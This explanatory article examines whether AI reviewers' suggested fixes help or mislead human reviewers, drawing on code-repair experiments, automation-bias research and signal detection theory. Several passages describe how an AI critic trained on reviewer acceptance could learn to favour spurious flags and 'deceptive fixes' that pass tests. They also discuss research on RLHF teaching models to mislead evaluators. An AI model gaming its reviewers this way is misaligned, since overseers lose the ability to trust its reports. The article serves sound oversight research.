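# Attaching suggested fixes to AI-detected flaws during human review

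## What a suggested fix adds to a reported flaw

In AI-assisted review, an AI system reports possible flaws in a piece of work, and a person decides whether each report is right. The work may be a computer program, an essay, a summary or another AI system's answer. Each report is a *flag*, a claim that a particular part of the work is flawed. Some tools also attach a *suggested fix*, a concrete replacement or edit. The fix gives the person more information, but also more to judge. Few researchers have directly compared flags with and without suggested fixes.

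### One flag, with and without a patch

Suppose an online shop uses a small Python function to work out a product's average rating from the list of stars that customers gave it:

```
def average_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

An AI reviewer flags the second line because an empty list has length zero, and dividing by zero makes Python stop with an error. The human reviewer then has to find out whether an empty list can ever reach the function, and whether anything bad happens if it does.

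Now the same flag arrives with a *patch*, which is a suggested fix to program code, shown as lines removed and lines added. This one removes nothing and adds two lines:

```
  def average_rating(ratings):
+     if len(ratings) == 0:
+         return 0
      return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

With the suggested fix, an empty list produces an average of 0 and the program keeps running. The reviewer has to decide whether the flaw is real, whether the fix is right, and what verdict the whole work deserves.

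Even with a patch attached, whether the flaw is real depends on the rest of the shop's program, but the patch may make the reported flaw easier to understand. In a book chapter on its static analysis tools, which check source code without running it, Google notes that an automated fix can act as extra documentation when the warning message is unclear.

Whether the fix is right depends on what the shop wants to show for a product nobody has rated, as well as on the code. A fix can also work and still fall short. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that turns a human reviewer's comment into a patch. In the paper's example, GPT-4o wrote a patch that did what the comment asked but used an outdated function that runs slower than the one Meta's engineers would now use.

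The verdict on the whole work depends on how much the flaw matters and on everything the AI reviewer did not flag. A crash on the page of every new product is serious, but the same flaw hardly matters in a script that someone runs once over a complete set of ratings. The length of the fix doesn't show how serious the flaw is, since leaving out two lines can crash a page.

Researchers who train AI systems to criticise work have also had to separate these judgements. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained their models on distinct tasks: deciding whether an answer contains flaws, writing a critique, deciding whether a given critique is valid and helpful, and writing a new answer that addresses the critique. A model can succeed at the last task even when the critique is mistaken. Similarly, the annotators of Meta's training data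 checked whether a review comment called for a code change, whether it gave clear instructions, and whether the patch addressed it accurately. None of these checks tested whether the comment was correct, so a patch that accurately carried out a reviewer's error could pass all three.

### The four cases

A *spurious flag*, or false positive, marks something that is not a flaw. A *wrong fix* leaves a real flaw in place or creates a new one. A flag can be right or wrong and an edit good or bad, which gives four cases. The shop's function can illustrate all four with the same flag and patch.

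| Case | What the shop's other code does | What is true | Error the case invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flag, right fix | Passes unrated products to the function and displays "no ratings yet" when the average is 0 | The page crashes, and the patch cures it | Dismissing the flag, or treating a serious crash as minor because the cure is short |
| Real flag, wrong fix | Passes unrated products to the function and prints whatever number comes back | The page crashes, and the patch replaces the crash with a false rating of 0 stars | Applying the patch because the flag is right, or dismissing the flag because the patch is wrong |
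| Spurious flag, harmless edit | Skips unrated products before it calls the function | Nothing is wrong, and the added lines never run | Recording a flaw that does not exist because the edit looks like good practice |
| Spurious flag, harmful edit | Catches the division error and displays "no ratings yet" | Nothing is wrong, and the patch suppresses an error on which the page relies | Confirming the flaw and breaking a working page |

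Which case applies depends on code elsewhere in the program, which appears in neither the flag nor the patch. A reviewer who studies only the patch, however closely, cannot tell the cases apart.

Tests catch only the errors they check for. If the shop's only test for an empty list checks that the function does not crash, the patch passes even if it puts 0 stars on every new product. It would then be a *deceptive fix*, which is a wrong fix that passes every available test, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

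Warnings from ordinary code-checking tools can also lead to harmful edits. Google's chapter gives the example of a warning about dead code, which is code that nothing in the program calls. Even if the warning is accurate, a developer who clears it by adding a call can cause untested code to run in a program that had been working well.

Some unhelpful flags are true. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked their raters to look for both hallucinated bugs, which do not exist, and nitpicks. A nitpick can be true and come with a correct fix, and still deserve almost no weight in the verdict.

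### The forms a fix takes

The lightest form of suggested fix is advice in prose. McAleese and colleagues studied CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that comments on quoted passages of code. In one of their examples, an AI-written function was supposed to open only files inside a certain directory, so it checked how the file's path began. CriticGPT's comment pointed out that a similarly named directory would pass this check and recommended a different library function, but somebody would still have to write the code.

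A before-and-after view shows the edited code next to the original. Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers in 2013 for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* Most of those who made suggestions about how to display fixes wanted this kind of preview before anything changed. Two proposed splitting the editor, with the current code on one side and the fixed code on the other.

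A one-click edit goes further because the tool makes the change itself. Programmers have had these "quick fixes" for years, and at Google a code author can apply one without leaving the code review tool. One developer in Johnson and colleagues' study sketched a dialog box that would let the user apply the whole fix, apply none of it, or go through it step by step.

The most extensive kind of suggested fix is a full rewrite. Saunders and colleagues describe a summary that said a story was set in a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in a video game. The critique pointed this out in one sentence. The refined answer repeated the whole summary, adding the name of the game and changing almost nothing else. Anyone checking a rewrite has to find the change first, and then make sure that nothing else changed.

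In some tasks, the flag and the fix are hard to separate. For sums of two six-digit numbers, Saunders and colleagues defined a critique as a wrong digit together with its correct value. But for a logic puzzle whose answer must satisfy a list of conditions, the critique was a condition that the answer failed to satisfy. A person can check that failure without knowing a correct solution, so a flag does not always need a fix to be easy to verify.

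### Reviewer and author

The *author* makes the work and decides which changes to apply, and the *reviewer* judges it. One person can be both, as when a programmer works alone with an AI assistant, but an author needs better work while a reviewer needs a correct judgement. The reviewer's need is clearest for a rater, a reviewer who only scores an AI system's output. If an AI system wrote the shop's function, the rater must score it as delivered, without the two added lines.

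Google's way of counting false positives suits authors. It counts a flag as an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it. For example, one check flags the Java method `contains`, which looks for a value in a table, because programmers often mean to look for a key. Sometimes the programmer did mean the value, so the flag is wrong, but the developer may still accept the edit to `containsValue` because the longer name is clearer. Google then does not count the flag as a false positive. It also counts a correct warning as a false positive if nobody understood it.

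That way of counting makes sense for a company that wants cleaner code, but it would be a mistake for a rater. A rater who confirms the flag on the same Java code because the edit is an improvement penalizes a correct program for a bug it doesn't have.

After a trial of their tool, Meta's designers showed the AI patches to authors and collapsed them for reviewers. Research on AI critics has a similar division. McAleese and colleagues distinguish self-correction, which uses criticism to improve an AI system's final answer, from *scalable oversight*, which aims to help a human judge assess answers correctly. Self-correction aims to produce a fix, but in scalable oversight a fix is useful only if it makes the judge's verdict more accurate.

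### Why oversight researchers care about the verdict

Reviewers' verdicts sometimes help train AI systems. In reward modelling, people give feedback on an AI system's behaviour, a second model (the reward model) learns from that feedback, and its scores guide the system's further training. The method depends on people who can tell good behaviour from bad, which becomes hard when the work is very long or very technical.

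In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling as a way around this. People first train a simple agent, A<sub>1</sub>, with unaided feedback. A<sub>1</sub> then helps them evaluate a more capable agent, A<sub>2</sub>, and they use these assisted judgements to train A<sub>2</sub>. At every later step, A<sub>k−1</sub> helps people evaluate A<sub>k</sub>. For instance, if A<sub>k</sub> writes fantasy novels, A<sub>k−1</sub> might summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so that the human judge does not have to read every page.

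The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing one, and that each helper has a simpler and narrower job than the agent under evaluation. Suggested fixes fit these assumptions slightly less well, because the helper must produce a correction as well as find the flaw. The judge must also assess the correction.

Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. They also expected humans to do a smaller share of the evaluation as the chain grows, which leaves fewer chances to catch an error. McAleese and colleagues regard critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling. They add that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could harm training. In the shop's case, raters who kept confirming the spurious flag because the patch looked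 prudent could teach a model to put such checks everywhere, including places where they hide an error that the program needs to raise.

### Automation bias, anchoring and rubber-stamping

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine missed it. If the shop's function also counted ratings from deleted accounts, a reviewer who looked only at the flagged line would make this error. In a commission error, people follow wrong advice, as when a reviewer applies the patch to a page that was working.

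Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms beside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated, and it suggested a diagnostic category, which is closer to a verdict than to a fix. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of this bias.

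*Anchoring* means staying close to the first answer one is shown. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked subjects to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

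A flag can anchor a reviewer's judgement even without a suggested fix. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* suggests that a report such as "AI content: 87%" may anchor a teacher's judgement before the teacher has assessed the paper in detail. A patch could also anchor the reviewer's thinking about the repair. A reviewer who has read `return 0` may wonder whether another value would be better, and never ask whether the function should receive unrated products at all. This applies anchoring by analogy, since Tversky and Kahneman's subjects were estimating numbers.

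*Rubber-stamping* means approving an item without checking it. A reviewer who does this may be just as careless with a colleague's patch, whereas an anchored reviewer may have worked hard for an hour. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier research on a trend towards less vigilance or more rubber-stamping in code review. It also cites studies of people judging code by its readability, plausibility or passing tests instead of its correctness. A deceptive fix passes the tests by definition, so it would get past a reviewer who relies on them.

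Rubber-stamping does no visible harm as long as the flags and fixes are right, so it is hard to detect from the *acceptance rate*, the share of suggestions that people apply or approve, rightly or wrongly. It is more informative to measure *discrimination*, which is how well a reviewer tells real flags from spurious ones, and the *threshold*, which is how readily the reviewer accepts either kind.

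Suppose a reviewer sees 100 flags, of which 60 are real and 40 are spurious. Without suggested fixes, the reviewer confirms 45 of the real flags and 10 of the spurious ones, for an acceptance rate of 55%. If attaching fixes raises the count to 54 real flags and still 10 spurious ones, the acceptance rate is 64% and the reviewer has become better at telling real flaws from spurious ones. If it raises the count to 54 real flags and 20 spurious ones, the acceptance rate is 74%, the highest of the three, but the reviewer is mostly just accepting more flags and is no better at telling real flaws from spurious ones than before.

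## Theoretical reasons why a fix could help or mislead a reviewer

A suggested fix could improve a reviewer's judgement because it is more specific than a criticism alone. It could also worsen it, because a reviewer can easily approve a sensible-looking edit even when the original had no flaw.

### How a fix can help

AI systems often make complaints that are too vague to check. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models written requirements and short Python programs, and asked whether each program met its requirement. Of 4,190 reasons the models gave for rejecting correct programs, 48% were general claims that the logic was wrong or a step was missing, often without an input on which the program would fail. A reviewer can do little with such a complaint except reread the whole program, whereas a patch at least shows which lines the AI would change.

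A patch can also clarify a confused explanation. In one of Jin and Chen's examples, a function for counting the digits of a number stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model noticed the wrong stopping point but described the flaw as missing digit-counting logic, which could send a programmer looking for code to add. A patch changing 12 to 0 would have made the error clear. Such confusion was common. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy programs from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, its explanation matched the symptom 98% of the time but the type of bug only 59% of the time, by GPT-4o's own grading.

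With a fix, the reviewer can also compare two versions instead of judging one. Without the fix, a reviewer deciding whether the shop's rating function is wrong has to think about every input it might receive. The patched and unpatched versions differ only for an empty list, so the reviewer can focus on that input and ask which result is right. The risk is that the reviewer may conclude the original was flawed because the patched version is better, when a patch can also improve code that has no flaw.

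Finally, a reviewer can run a patch, but not a description of a flaw. If a test fails on the original program and passes on the patched one, the reviewer knows that the two versions behave differently and has a concrete case to examine. Suggested edits to essays and summaries can rarely be tested this way, so reviewers have to rely much more on whether the edit sounds right.

### How much a plausible fix proves

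Suppose an AI reviewer sends 200 flags, of which 140 are real and 60 are spurious. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented. Before looking at any fixes, the reviewer should put the odds that a flag is real at 140 to 60, or 7 to 3. A plausible fix should change those odds only as far as this likelihood ratio differs from 1:

```
P(plausible fix | real flaw) / P(plausible fix | spurious flag)
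```

The numerator is the chance that the AI writes a plausible fix when the flaw is real, and the denominator is the chance that it writes one when the flag is spurious. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the AI can write plausible fixes for 90% of real flaws but only 30% of spurious flags, the ratio is 3 and the odds rise to 7 to 1. Of the 144 flags with plausible fixes, 126 are real, or 87.5%. But if it can write plausible fixes for 95% of real flaws and 90% of spurious flags, the ratio is about 1.06. Then 133 of the 187 flags with plausible fixes are real, or about 71%, compared with the 70% the reviewer could have assumed without reading the fixes.

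There are good reasons to expect a ratio near 1. Language models can write a fluent correction to almost anything, so if a tool attaches a fix to every flag, the presence of a fix doesn't help a reviewer tell real flaws from false ones. The ratio could even fall below 1, because almost any small edit that preserves the behaviour of working code will look fine, while a real flaw in a program's design may have no short, convincing fix.

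Jin and Chen's main experiment supports this worry. They showed five models both a correct program and a buggy one for each of more than 700 programming tasks. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was no. On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of correct programs with the shortest prompt, 58.5% with the explanation prompt and 73.2% with the fullest prompt. Compared with the explanation prompt, the fullest prompt raised the rate of wrong rejections for four of the five models on all three sets of tasks, and lowered it for Llama 3.1 8B. The fullest prompt also dropped the request to explain a "yes", so these differences may not be due only to asking for a fix. The five models are no longer the strongest available, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

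The experiment also suggests that asking an AI system for fixes can change which flags it raises, before the reviewer sees any of them. Suppose 140 of 200 flags are real, or 70%, and asking for fixes adds 40 spurious flags. The share of real flags falls to 58%, and the fixes would need a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 to bring the reviewer's confidence in a flag back to 70%.

Testing the fix can provide better evidence than its plausibility, and Jin and Chen built a filter on this idea. Whenever a model rejected a program and wrote a fix, the filter ran both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement. The results roughly match the four cases in the shop example:

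- If the original fails and the fix passes, the flag was probably real and the fix right.
- If both fail, the fix may be wrong or the extra tests may demand too much, so the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and the model can judge again, up to twice.
- If both pass with the same outputs, the flag was probably spurious and the edit harmless.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the flag was probably spurious and the edit harmful.

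The filter cut the average rate of wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, a larger set of similar tasks. Part of this improvement may have little to do with the fixes, because the filter overturns a rejection whenever the original program passes the tests, even if the fix fails. Anyone with the tests could have gotten that result by running the original alone. Few reviewers have tests as good as a benchmark's, which were written to decide whether a solution is correct. On QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known bugs and less thorough tests, the filter made several models accept slightly more of the buggy programs.

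A test may also give the same result whether a flag is real or spurious. If someone tests the shop's function on an empty list, the original crashes and the patched version returns 0, even if the rest of the program never sends it an empty list. The likelihood ratio for this result is therefore exactly 1, so the test gives the reviewer no evidence about whether customers ever see the crash. A more useful test would open the page of a product with no ratings and check what appears, though somebody would still have to decide what ought to appear.

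### How a fix can mislead

Besides anchoring the reviewer to one kind of repair, a fix changes how much work it takes to agree or disagree. Without a fix, someone who agrees with a flag still has to write the repair, and may discover in doing so that the flag was wrong. With a patch, agreeing may take one click, while disagreeing can still mean tracing the code, explaining the objection or writing an alternative. A tired reviewer would then have a reason to approve the patch just because approving takes less work, regardless of the evidence.

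Approving a harmless fix can seem sensible even when the flag is doubtful. Two extra lines of code that never run do almost no harm, while investigating them might take twenty minutes. The code's author may reasonably accept the fix without investigating, but a rater still needs to know whether the flag is real.

Patches may also draw attention away from flaws that the AI missed. A reviewer with half an hour who spends four minutes on each of six patches has six minutes left for the rest of the program. Patches could instead save time by making real flaws quicker to confirm, but the reviewer may then finish early rather than use that time on the unflagged lines.

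### Dependent verification

Survey researchers have studied a similar problem. In *dependent verification*, a checker sees the first worker's result and looks for errors in it. In *independent verification*, the checker works without seeing that result. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that dependent verification tends to find only a fraction of the errors. In its experiments, people checking codes that others had assigned missed at least half of the errors, and people checking lists of housing units added only 81% of the missing units. The missing units are comparable to flaws that an AI reviewer did not flag. Independent verification finds more errors, but it costs more, is harder to organise and still produces errors.

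*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies four principles from Lyberg and colleagues' work to people who check AI suggestions.

The first principle is that people try to save mental effort. Beck and colleagues expected that when one answer brings extra work, such as a justification or a follow-up question, people would notice and start to favour the easier answer. In their experiment, people corrected the AI less when corrections took more effort. When a reviewer is shown a suggested fix, the easier answer is usually to approve it.

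People also rely on rules of thumb instead of assessing each case. Beck and colleagues focused on first impressions, predicting that the quality of the first three of ten suggestions would affect how people treated the rest. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who received excellent patches at first might stop testing the later ones.

The third principle is that liking, similarity and an impression of competence can override reasoning. Beck and colleagues connected this to people's attitudes towards AI. The code style of a patch might have a similar effect. A patch that follows the project's naming conventions and has a neat comment looks like a good colleague's work, even if it fixes nothing.

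People expect logic rather than randomness, so they assume that a suggestion came from some orderly process. A reviewer who cannot see why a patch is needed may therefore conclude that they have missed something. Beck and colleagues did not test this principle because they could not observe what people assumed about the system.

All four principles also apply to a flag without a fix, since the reviewer is already checking someone else's result. A fix may strengthen the effects because it looks more like finished work, but the survey experiments did not test that. The experiments support having the reviewer look at the work before seeing any AI output more than they support removing the fixes and keeping the flags.

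### Why a higher acceptance rate can mislead

Suppose the reviewer assesses the same 200 invented flags under three conditions. Without fixes, the reviewer accepts 70% of the real flags and 20% of the spurious ones. The other two rows of the table show what might happen if fixes helped the reviewer tell real flags from spurious ones, and what might happen if they lowered the reviewer's threshold for accepting a flag.

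| Condition | Real flags accepted (of 140) | Spurious flags accepted (of 60) | Total accepted | Accepted flags that are real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixes | 98 (70%) | 12 (20%) | 110 | 89% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Fixes improve discrimination | 119 (85%) | 9 (15%) | 128 | 93% | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| Fixes lower the threshold | 126 (90%) | 30 (50%) | 156 | 81% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

The acceptance rate is 55% without fixes, 64% if fixes help the reviewer tell real flaws from false ones, and 78% if they lower the reviewer's threshold for accepting a flag. As in the earlier example with 100 flags, acceptance rises in both cases, and it rises more when the reviewer becomes more lenient.

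The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a standard model of how people tell a signal from noise. Each flag leaves the reviewer with a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong, and the reviewer accepts the flag if the impression is strong enough. Real flags give stronger impressions on average than false ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. The distance between their centres, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discrimination, which is how well the reviewer can tell real flags from false ones. The *criterion*, *c*, measures where the reviewer puts the threshold for accepting a flag.

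Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to people who receive advice from an AI system. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The formulas are:

```
d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
c  = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]
```

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.524 and z(0.2) is about −0.842. For the reviewer without fixes, d′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37, and c is −½ × (0.524 − 0.842), or about 0.16. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards rejecting advice, and a negative c means a lean towards accepting it. In the last row of the table, d′ has fallen slightly while c has dropped from 0.16 to −0.64, so the reviewer is much more willing to accept advice but no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

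Counting correct verdicts would not reveal this either. Without fixes, the reviewer gets 146 of the 200 flags right (98 real flags accepted and 48 spurious ones rejected). With the lower threshold, the reviewer gets 156 right, because most of the flags are real and accepting more of them produces more correct verdicts. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same point about research on AI assistance, which often measures accuracy and agreement with the AI and so misses changes in how much evidence people require.

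A lower threshold isn't always a mistake. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person who wants the best results should lean further towards yes after a system has raised an alert. The right amount of leaning depends on how common real signals are and on the costs and benefits of each outcome, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. For a reviewer of flags, the standard result is:

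```
β* = (spurious flags / real flags)
     × (cost of accepting a spurious flag / cost of dismissing a real one)
```

The reviewer should accept a flag when the evidence is at least β\* times as likely to come from a real flag as from a spurious one. The best criterion c is then ln(β\*)/d′. If both mistakes are equally bad, β\* is the ratio of spurious to real flags, 60/140 or 0.43, and the best c for the reviewer without fixes is about −0.62, very close to the lenient reviewer's −0.64. If accepting a spurious flag is three times as bad as dismissing a real one, β\* is 1.29 and the best c is about 0.18, close to the criterion the reviewer without fixes already used.

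A harmless-looking fix could move a sensible reviewer from the higher threshold for accepting flags to the lower one by making a wrongly accepted flag seem less harmful. It may be less harmful for an author, but a rater who accepts a spurious flag gets the score just as wrong with or without the fix. In the example, lowering the threshold does more harm than good if accepting a spurious flag is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as dismissing a real one.

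Real people don't always lean towards accepting advice. Berger and colleagues analysed ten sets of human decisions made with AI advice, on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfake videos. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and strongly reluctant to accept any. Adding explanations produced no clear overall change in either measure. But these figures cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. A reviewer who reads the flag and the patch before forming an opinion may have no judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's.

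The formulas also apply to AI reviewers if a rejected program counts as flagged. Jin and Chen's error rates on MBPP give Gemini 2.0 Flash a d′ of 1.66 with the shortest prompt and 1.69 with the prompt that asked for explanations and fixes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, d′ was 1.29 with both. But c fell from −0.44 to −0.58 for Gemini and from −0.86 to −0.96 for Claude. On these tasks, the fuller prompt made both models more likely to reject programs but hardly better at telling buggy programs from correct ones. A lenient human reviewer would then be judging flags from a model that is also lenient.

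### What a critic could learn from acceptance

Suppose a company trains the AI critic that writes the flags and fixes by rewarding it whenever a person accepts a suggestion. In the lower-threshold example, people accept half of the spurious flags. If they accept only 30% of flags about real design flaws, because those fixes require long rewrites, the critic earns more reward, on average, from a spurious flag than from a real one. Training would then favour short edits, familiar-looking code and extra checks that never run, even if the critic had no intention to deceive.

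This is still an argument about incentives, and the closest evidence is indirect. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) describes training a model to write review comments. In one version, the reward depended on how well a second model could turn each comment into the expected code change. The paper reports that the comments were easier for the second model to implement after training. They may have become clearer, or they may have moved towards simpler changes. The experiment also did not include a person deciding whether to accept the comments.

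Cursor, the AI code editor company, already uses people's actions to improve its AI reviewer, Bugbot. Kaplan (2026), in *Building a better Bugbot*, describes a "resolution rate", the share of reported bugs that the code's author resolves before the code is merged, as judged by an AI model. Across 40 major experiments, Cursor's engineers raised this rate from 52% to over 70%. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, treats unresolved reports as false positives and explains that Bugbot now also learns rules from developers' reactions and replies.

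Like Google's count of effective false positives, the resolution rate depends on whether authors acted on a report, so a harmless edit made in response to a spurious flag still raises the rate. Cursor's engineers also test Bugbot on code with bugs that people have marked, and Bugbot learns from human reviewers' comments about problems it missed. Kaplan announced the beta version of automatic fixes only after describing the rise to 70%, so we can't infer from that rise how automatic fixes affect the rate.

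Some review comments are easier to act on than others. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* gives resolution rates of 36% to 43% for its AI reviewer's comments on readability, bugs and maintainability. Developers were less likely to resolve design comments straight away, since these often needed broader changes or more discussion. A critic trained on these outcomes and rewarded for acceptance might favour small, local comments, even in programs where the design was the bigger problem.

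The evidence that training on human approval makes AI systems misleading now seems weaker than it once did. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to produce answers that people rate highly. In its programming experiment, human approval rose by 14.3% with barely any gain in correctness, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs in the experimental setup may explain much of this. When they corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a LessWrong post with the same title, they add that they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

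Developers can avoid rewarding a critic for reviewers' approval. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic trained without human supervision to give feedback that helped another model correct its code. Such a critic isn't rewarded for persuading a reviewer, but its reward still depends on how well the developers can recognise a successful correction. If they rely on tests, a deceptive fix that passes them gets the same reward as a correct one. The critic may also go unpenalised for a false flag if the program still works after the unnecessary edit.

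## Experiments in which programmers repair bugs with a suggested patch

Researchers have run several experiments in which programmers repair real bugs with or without a suggested patch. The programmers had to fix each bug, not decide whether it existed, so the results don't directly measure how reviewers judge whether a flagged bug is real, but they do show what people do with a patch that might be wrong. In some experiments, the comparison group was told where the bug was but saw no patch, which is close to comparing a flag alone with a flag and a suggested fix.

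Nearly all the patches came from *automated program repair* tools. A typical tool starts with a program that fails a test, tries many small edits, and outputs an edit once the program passes every test. Because an edit can pass every test and still be wrong, these tools regularly produce deceptive fixes along with correct ones.

### A location with and without a patch

*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 95 people: 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers from 11 companies, and 23 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person could work on up to five real bugs in Java programs. Everyone received the bug reports and tests, along with one of three aids for each bug: the name of the method (a named block of code) that contained the bug, a low-quality patch, or a high-quality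 patch.

Giving programmers the method name is much like flagging a flaw without suggesting a fix. The comparison isn't perfect, because the programmers with patches got a more precise location, down to particular lines, as well as a proposed repair.

Two repair tools had each produced one patch for each of the five bugs, and all ten patches passed the tests. In an earlier survey, 85 developers and students had ranked the patches by how acceptable they seemed, and Tao and colleagues called the higher-ranked patch for each bug "high-quality". Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, later noted that only three of the five high-quality patches were correct.

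One of the bugs was in a loop that copies pieces of text from a list into an array. In simplified form, with some names changed, it looked like this:

```
for (int i = 0; i < count; i++) {
    SubString piece = pieces.get(i);
    args[i+1] = piece.toString();
}
```

If a piece of text is missing, `piece` is null and the program crashes on the third line. The high-quality patch copies a piece only if it exists:

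```
      SubString piece = pieces.get(i);
+     if (piece != null) {
          args[i+1] = piece.toString();
+     }
```

The low-quality patch replaces the line that crashed:

```
      SubString piece = pieces.get(i);
-     args[i+1] = piece.toString();
+     args[count + 1] = new Integer(leftContext.length);
```

This patch also stops the crash, and it passed every test, but the loop no longer copies any text. Instead, it writes the same unrelated number into the same place each time.

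The participants submitted 337 patches of their own. Tao and colleagues counted a patch as correct only if it passed the tests and behaved like the repair the program's developers had made.

| Aid | Patches submitted | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method name only | 109 | 52 (48%) | 17.3 minutes |
| High-quality patch | 116 | 82 (71%) | 14.7 minutes |
| Low-quality patch | 112 | 37 (33%) | 16.3 minutes |

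The benefit of high-quality patches remained clear after Tao and colleagues adjusted for the bug, the type of participant and Java experience. The harm from low-quality patches was less certain. After the same adjustments, a difference at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if low-quality patches had no effect. The differences in time could also be due to chance.

Across both kinds of patch, 119 of 228 repairs were correct (52%), barely better than the 48% for people who saw only the method name. A tool that produced equal numbers of both kinds would therefore have helped very little on average, even though individual patches made a large difference.

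The benefit also depended on the bug. The hardest bug was a missing condition five lines above the line that crashed. With the high-quality patch, 70% of the submitted repairs were correct, and nobody in the other two groups repaired it. But on the loop shown above, which people rated the easiest bug, those who had only the method name did better than either group with a patch. Checking for a missing value is such a common repair that most people probably didn't need a suggestion. If the same is true of flags, a suggested fix would be most useful when the reviewer can't work out the flaw from the flag alone.

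Tao and colleagues tried to discourage blind copying by warning people that the patches might not work, telling them that extra tests were being held back, and asking them to justify their repairs. They took the similar working times as a sign that few people had copied a patch blindly. That is plausible, but someone could also spend fifteen minutes trying to understand a bug, fail, and then paste in the patch.

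### Patches that pass every test

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, separated correct patches from deceptive ones. They recruited 40 graduate and final-year undergraduate students with a median of six years' programming experience. Each worked on four bugs, with about 30 minutes for each, which made 160 sessions. The study's nine bugs came from Defects4J, a standard collection of real bugs in open-source Java programs.

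Each student repaired one bug with no suggestion, one with the repair the project's developers had written, one with a correct patch from a repair tool, and one with a deceptive patch from a repair tool. The students didn't know which kind of suggestion they had. The instructions warned them that the suggestion might not help and that passing all the tests did not prove the bug was gone. Eladawy and colleagues then checked the submitted patches by reading them and by running tests the students had not seen.

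| Suggestion | Correct repair | Passed the tests but was wrong | Failed a test | No patch submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive patch from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct patch from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developers' own repair | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The rows add up to 169 because Eladawy and colleagues counted nine sessions in both rows. In those sessions, programmers worked on a bug for which the tool's correct patch was identical to the developers' repair.

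Students succeeded in 83 of 89 cases (93.3%) when they had a correct suggestion of either kind. When they had a deceptive suggestion, 27 of 40 students (67.5%) submitted a patch that passed the project's tests but was wrong, compared with six of 40 without a suggestion.

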